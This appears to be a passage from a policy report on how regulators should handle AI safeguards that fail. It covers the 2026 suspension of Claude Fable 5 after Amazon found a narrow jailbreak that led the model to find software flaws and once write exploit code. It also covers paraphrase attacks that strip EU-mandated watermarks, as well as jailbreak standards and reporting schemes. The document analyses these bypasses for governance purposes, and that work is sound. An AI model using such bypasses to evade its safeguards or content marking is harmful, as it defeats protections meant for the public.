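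Publishing the gaps could help attackers, but the developer can describe a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, describing its fine-tuning methods only in general terms and keeping the fine-tuned weights private. The developer of a hosted model should also state how quickly it expects to detect and repair a break, because the hosted release in the example was worthwhile only if breaks were repaired quickly.

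For an open-weight model, the developer should publish results from testing the model without the safeguard, because some users will have that version. The developer should still set a date for retesting, because companies that built products on the model need to know when to add their own filters or switch to a newer version.

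## Writing rules that rely on safeguards which may fail

Developers can plan on their own for a safeguard to be broken, but governments also write rules that depend on safeguards. In June 2026, the US government learned of a way around a newly released model's safeguards and had no agreed procedure for responding. The model was offline for almost three weeks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

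Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. Anthropic warned at launch that it probably could not make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 that week, and its researchers found a way to get the model to identify software flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic but that the government found out almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes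 to fix the bypass or withdraw the model.

A formal order from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening.

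Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It said the order gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described the technique only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The flaws Anthropic had seen were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued that recalling models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry.

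On June 30, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement had left this out, so the government had somewhat more reason for concern than that statement suggested. But Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all eight could do it.

Less is known about the government's reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly. Sacks also said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, and that officials increasingly distrusted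 how Anthropic chose the organizations that could use its Mythos models. The bypass may therefore have been only part of the reason for the order. An administration official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). If Anthropic is right that other models could do the same things, that is hard to reconcile with an order based only on the bypass.

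Katie Moussouris, a security executive, reviewed the findings at Anthropic's request. Fortune (2026) reports that she summarized the technique as "Fix this code." She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the research, because defenders need every AI model to help them this way. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the controls hurt defenders and did nothing to impede attackers.

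Legal scholars disagreed about whether the government had the power to issue the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found that it plausibly did, but that the facts were unclear. After the letter became public, *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review cast more doubt on the government's authority. The Commerce Department had cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, but its order covered foreign nationals from every country. Users of a hosted model also never receive its weights or source code, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything to them.

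Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the new classifier. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 was available again on July 1. If CAISI did consider the original safeguards that strong, a few days of testing before the order might have made the suspension unnecessary.

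### Preparing for the first break

Anthropic had warned the public to expect jailbreaks, so a regulator could have planned for one before the launch. The most important decision is which jailbreaks justify a suspension. If outsiders found one minor jailbreak a month and each took the model offline for 19 days, as this one did, customers would be without it for 62% of the year.

The regulator and the developer could agree on a schedule like the invented one below. It would need a shared severity scale such as the one Anthropic later drafted.

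| What the bypass provides | Access during the repair | Condition for closing the case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that other available models don't | Unchanged | Developer records the bypass and decides whether to fix it |
| New harmful help with one type of task | An older model handles those tasks | Repair within 14 days |
| New harmful help across a whole subject | Developer blocks the subject for everyone | Outside testers confirm the repair |

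Amazon's finding belongs in the first row if Anthropic's account is right, and in one of the other rows if Sacks's is. People who used Fable 5 for translation or accounting would have kept their access in every row. Anthropic already had the means to do what the middle row describes, since it was sending blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Separating dangerous code requests from ordinary ones would have been harder, and a hurried block would probably have stopped a lot of normal programming.

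Somebody must also decide quickly which row of the schedule applies. A technical agency such as CAISI could receive the evidence, reproduce the bypass and try the same task on other models. Testing other models need not take long, because Anthropic said on the evening of the order that it had already found some that could discover the same flaws. The agency would have to run its own tests, since a developer has a stake in the result.

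The settlement later provided some of this. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and round-the-clock monitoring of its main reporting channels. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic also agreed to collaborate with the government on future releases. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, but said this should not become the long-term default.

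These are agreements between companies and an administration, and either side could abandon them. Rozenshtein argued that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure. Congress was still considering bills on advanced AI that autumn.

### The European duty to mark AI-generated content

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act relies on a safeguard. It requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as current technology allows, with some allowance for cost. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, so the grace period has just ended.

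Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary and not conclusive proof of compliance. Signatories must generally mark images, audio, video and formatted documents with both digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs no mark. Plain text therefore has no backup if its easily damaged watermark fails, and watermarks are least reliable in plain text.

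The Code's robustness requirement says that marks must survive ordinary processing, including compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. Signatories must also assess how well the marks withstand deliberate removal, copying and tampering. They measure both by how often the detector makes mistakes. The Code calls for low error rates but sets no maximum.

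Requiring text watermarks to survive paraphrasing is ambitious, because paraphrasing has often removed them. Anthropic, which has signed the Code, warns that Claude's mark may be undetectable after heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation. For six of its older models, the watermark may also be unreliable if a customer changes certain settings that control how the model picks words. These weaknesses don't necessarily violate the Code, because signatories have to meet the requirement only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. If attackers defeat every known text watermark, the legal duty may weaken because the state of the art will be worse.

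Signatories must test their marks before launch and regularly afterward. They can use their own benchmarks until recognized ones exist, and they choose which plausible attacks to consider. They may bring in independent experts but don't have to. Most developers of image-classifier defenses tested their work in much the same way before outsiders broke it.

Suppose someone publishes a free tool in February 2027 that reliably strips a company's watermark. The company must follow up on any well-supported report of a shortcoming and take "appropriate" corrective action. The Code's testing provisions set no deadline for this and don't require the company to announce the break. If the company replaces its detector, the new one must work at least as well and still recognize content marked earlier. If the company shuts its detector down without replacing it, it must give the detector to the authorities.

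Keeping old marks readable makes sense when attackers can remove them, because most existing content will still carry its mark. It is riskier when attackers can forge them, since a detector that still accepts the old mark will also accept forgeries. The Code requires timestamps in signed metadata where the system can provide them, which could help distinguish older files from later forgeries. A detector for plain text would need to warn users that the old mark is now weak evidence.

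### Techniques, results and procedures

A regulator can require companies to use a named technique, achieve a stated result, or follow a procedure for testing and repair. In a hypothetical example, a regulator wants detectors to recognize 90% of watermarked 500-word texts after automatic paraphrasing. A company's watermark meets this target at launch, but in month six a new tool cuts the detection rate to 30%.

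| What the rule requires | The company's legal position in month six | What happens to the protection |
|---|---|---|
| A named watermark | Still complies | It stays broken until the regulator changes the rule |
| Detection of 90% of paraphrased texts | Breaks the rule immediately | It recovers only if a better method exists |
| Regular tests, with reports and repairs by a deadline | Complies if it acts in time | It depends on the deadline and on what happens if the repair fails |

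When a rule names a technique, inspections are easy because an inspector only has to check that the company uses it. But if a named watermark stops working and the regulator needs two years to amend the rule, the company can keep using it for those two years and still comply. It might even break the law by switching to a better one. The European Commission plans to review its Code at least every two years, so a named method could remain in it long after it fails. The Code reduces this danger by allowing alternatives that perform at least as well.

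A rule that requires a result leaves companies free to change methods, but it can require something that nobody knows how to do. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that US officials wanted safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass, although many security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way. Under such a rule, a regulator would have to ban every capable model or overlook violations. If a company breaks the law when its safeguard fails, it also has a strong reason to avoid looking for failures or to keep quiet about them.

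A procedure gives the company a lawful way to deal with a break, but the company could test every quarter, file every report and never fix anything. The rule therefore has to include a measured result that triggers a repair, and a fallback if the repair doesn't work. In the example, a detection rate below 90% could start a 60-day repair period. If the company missed the deadline, it would have to tell everyone who uses the detector that they can no longer infer much from a missing mark.

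The EU combines all three approaches. Its Code names metadata and watermarks, requires four qualities without quantifying them, and requires testing and correction without setting a deadline. Adding numbers and a deadline would help the Code deal with a broken safeguard more than choosing a different watermark would.

### How cryptographers retire a weakened method

Governments already have a way to replace weakening security methods. SHA-1, published in 1995, reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, which people can sign to show that the file is genuine. It is secure only if nobody can make two different files with the same fingerprint. In 2005, researchers showed how to do this with about 2,000 times less work than the design was meant to require, though the attack was still impractical.

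NIST discouraged the use of SHA-1 for new signatures from 2011 and banned most such uses after 2013, though people could still check old signatures. Researchers demonstrated the first working attack in 2017, when they produced two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. In 2022, NIST told users to finish replacing SHA-1 by the end of 2030.

NIST's guidance classifies a method as acceptable, deprecated (allowed, but at the user's risk), disallowed, or usable only for material it already protects. A regulator could do the same with watermarks. If a new attack lowered detection of paraphrased text from 95% to 85%, the regulator could deprecate the watermark and set a date for companies to replace it. If detection fell to 30%, the regulator could disallow the watermark for new text but keep the detector running for old text. Companies would know the consequences of each result in advance,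 and after a partial break they could prepare instead of responding to an emergency.

The timetable is harder to copy. Twelve years passed between the first serious attack on SHA-1 and the first pair of different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and NIST had standardized stronger replacements in 2002. Many AI safeguards have failed within months, and often no proven replacement exists. A rule for AI safeguards therefore needs much shorter deadlines and instructions for how companies should operate when they have nothing better to switch to.

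### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

A rule can avoid demanding the impossible by requiring only what other companies have already achieved. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues set out alongside the group's leaderboard, takes this approach to weapons of mass harm and cyberattacks. A model meets the standard if its developer has deployed reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards and no known or easily found jailbreak built from a set of common techniques can reliably extract usable harmful help.

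Several developers already use publicly described defenses against these jailbreaks, so a company whose model fails can't plausibly argue that the problem has no solution. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems or use it to decide which models need the closest testing.

Passing the test is much less informative than failing it. Version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did well on it despite having a universal jailbreak that became known later. The test also counts only universal jailbreaks, so a narrow bypass like Amazon's would not affect the result. A regulator who acted only on this standard would have left Fable 5 online in June.

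The automatic graders missed about 24% of the successful answers that people identified in a validation sample. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 80% of requests would appear to work on about 61%, below the 75% it needs to count as universal. If passing had legal consequences, the regulator would need people to check the borderline cases.

Results for an older version of a model can't replace a new test. Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the expert's set and Grok 4.5 had none, but Grok 4.5 had about as many or more in every other subject. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release and to revise the standard as attacks improve. A law that referred permanently to Version 1.0 would miss those revisions, while one that automatically adopted them would let a private group change companies' legal duties. A regulator could instead review each version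 before adopting it.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, also calls for a shared test. It states that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work and makes seven recommendations toward one.

### Expiry dates, reports and paid attackers

If approval of a safeguard has no end date, the regulator must prove that the safeguard has failed before withdrawing approval. If approval expires, the company must show that the safeguard still works to renew it. An expiry date also limits how long a break can go unnoticed. If a break is equally likely at any time between two tests, and the next test will reveal it, the break goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, which is six months with yearly tests and six weeks with quarterly ones.

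Some events should bring the next test forward, such as a new version of the model, a published attack on a similar safeguard, or a sharp drop in the cost of attacks. On a fixed schedule, a new attack method that appeared the day after a test would go untried until the next one.

Regulators also need to hear about breaks that companies already know of. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programs they have for reporting security flaws. They also cite legal scholars' warning that developers may avoid documenting risks because plaintiffs could use the records to prove negligence. Voluntary reporting is therefore likely to leave out some of the worst cases.

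They propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, tell every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at the same time, and keep the details private while developers fix it. Afterward, it would help the finder publish, arrange a reward, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long repairs take. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports about AI systems into the center's process, though developers can still decline to take part.

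Published repair times would also let forecasters check a developer's promise to fix breaks within days against its past performance. The clearinghouse could ask professional testers to register each serious attack before starting it. The record would then include failed attacks as well as successful ones, so forecasters could estimate how often serious attacks succeed.

Reporting can't reveal weaknesses that nobody has looked for. Regulators could pay for a set number of hours of attacks on any safeguard that a rule depends on, including obscure ones that attract no volunteers. The regulator should choose the testers, who should be free to publish their results once any weaknesses are fixed. A company that hires its own testers can pick a lenient team or keep the results private.

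The cost of all this would be hardest on small companies. If an outside test costs $150,000, quarterly testing costs $600,000 a year. That is 0.006% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $3 million. A rule meant to control the largest developers could therefore also reduce the competition they face.

The Code addresses part of this problem by letting companies use marks, detectors and test results from the developer of the underlying model or from a specialist. One test could then serve hundreds of small companies, but they would all depend on the same watermark and would all lose it if it were broken. A regulator could also pay for testing through a levy based on revenue, and require frequent tests only where a failure would do serious harm. Large companies object to the burden as well. Google called the first draft of the Code too prescriptive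 and inflexible, and complained that many provisions in the second were still disproportionate or uncertain, or lacked a clear legal basis.

Frequent reports of breaks could also cause needless alarm, as the response to Amazon's finding suggests. A regulator under public pressure might treat every bypass as a scandal, and companies would respond by blocking more harmless requests. Anthropic's repair did this to programmers, although the company said the bypass had given attackers little or nothing new. Publishing only totals for minor bypasses and individual notices for serious ones would reduce the pressure. It would also make it more important to grade correctly how severe each bypass is, so the developer should not do the grading alone.

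Most of these measures work only if the company can still change the product. A repair deadline is useless for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and an expired approval can stop only new distribution. Regulators therefore have to apply the strictest tests before the company releases the weights, and include a test of what the model can do with its safeguards removed.
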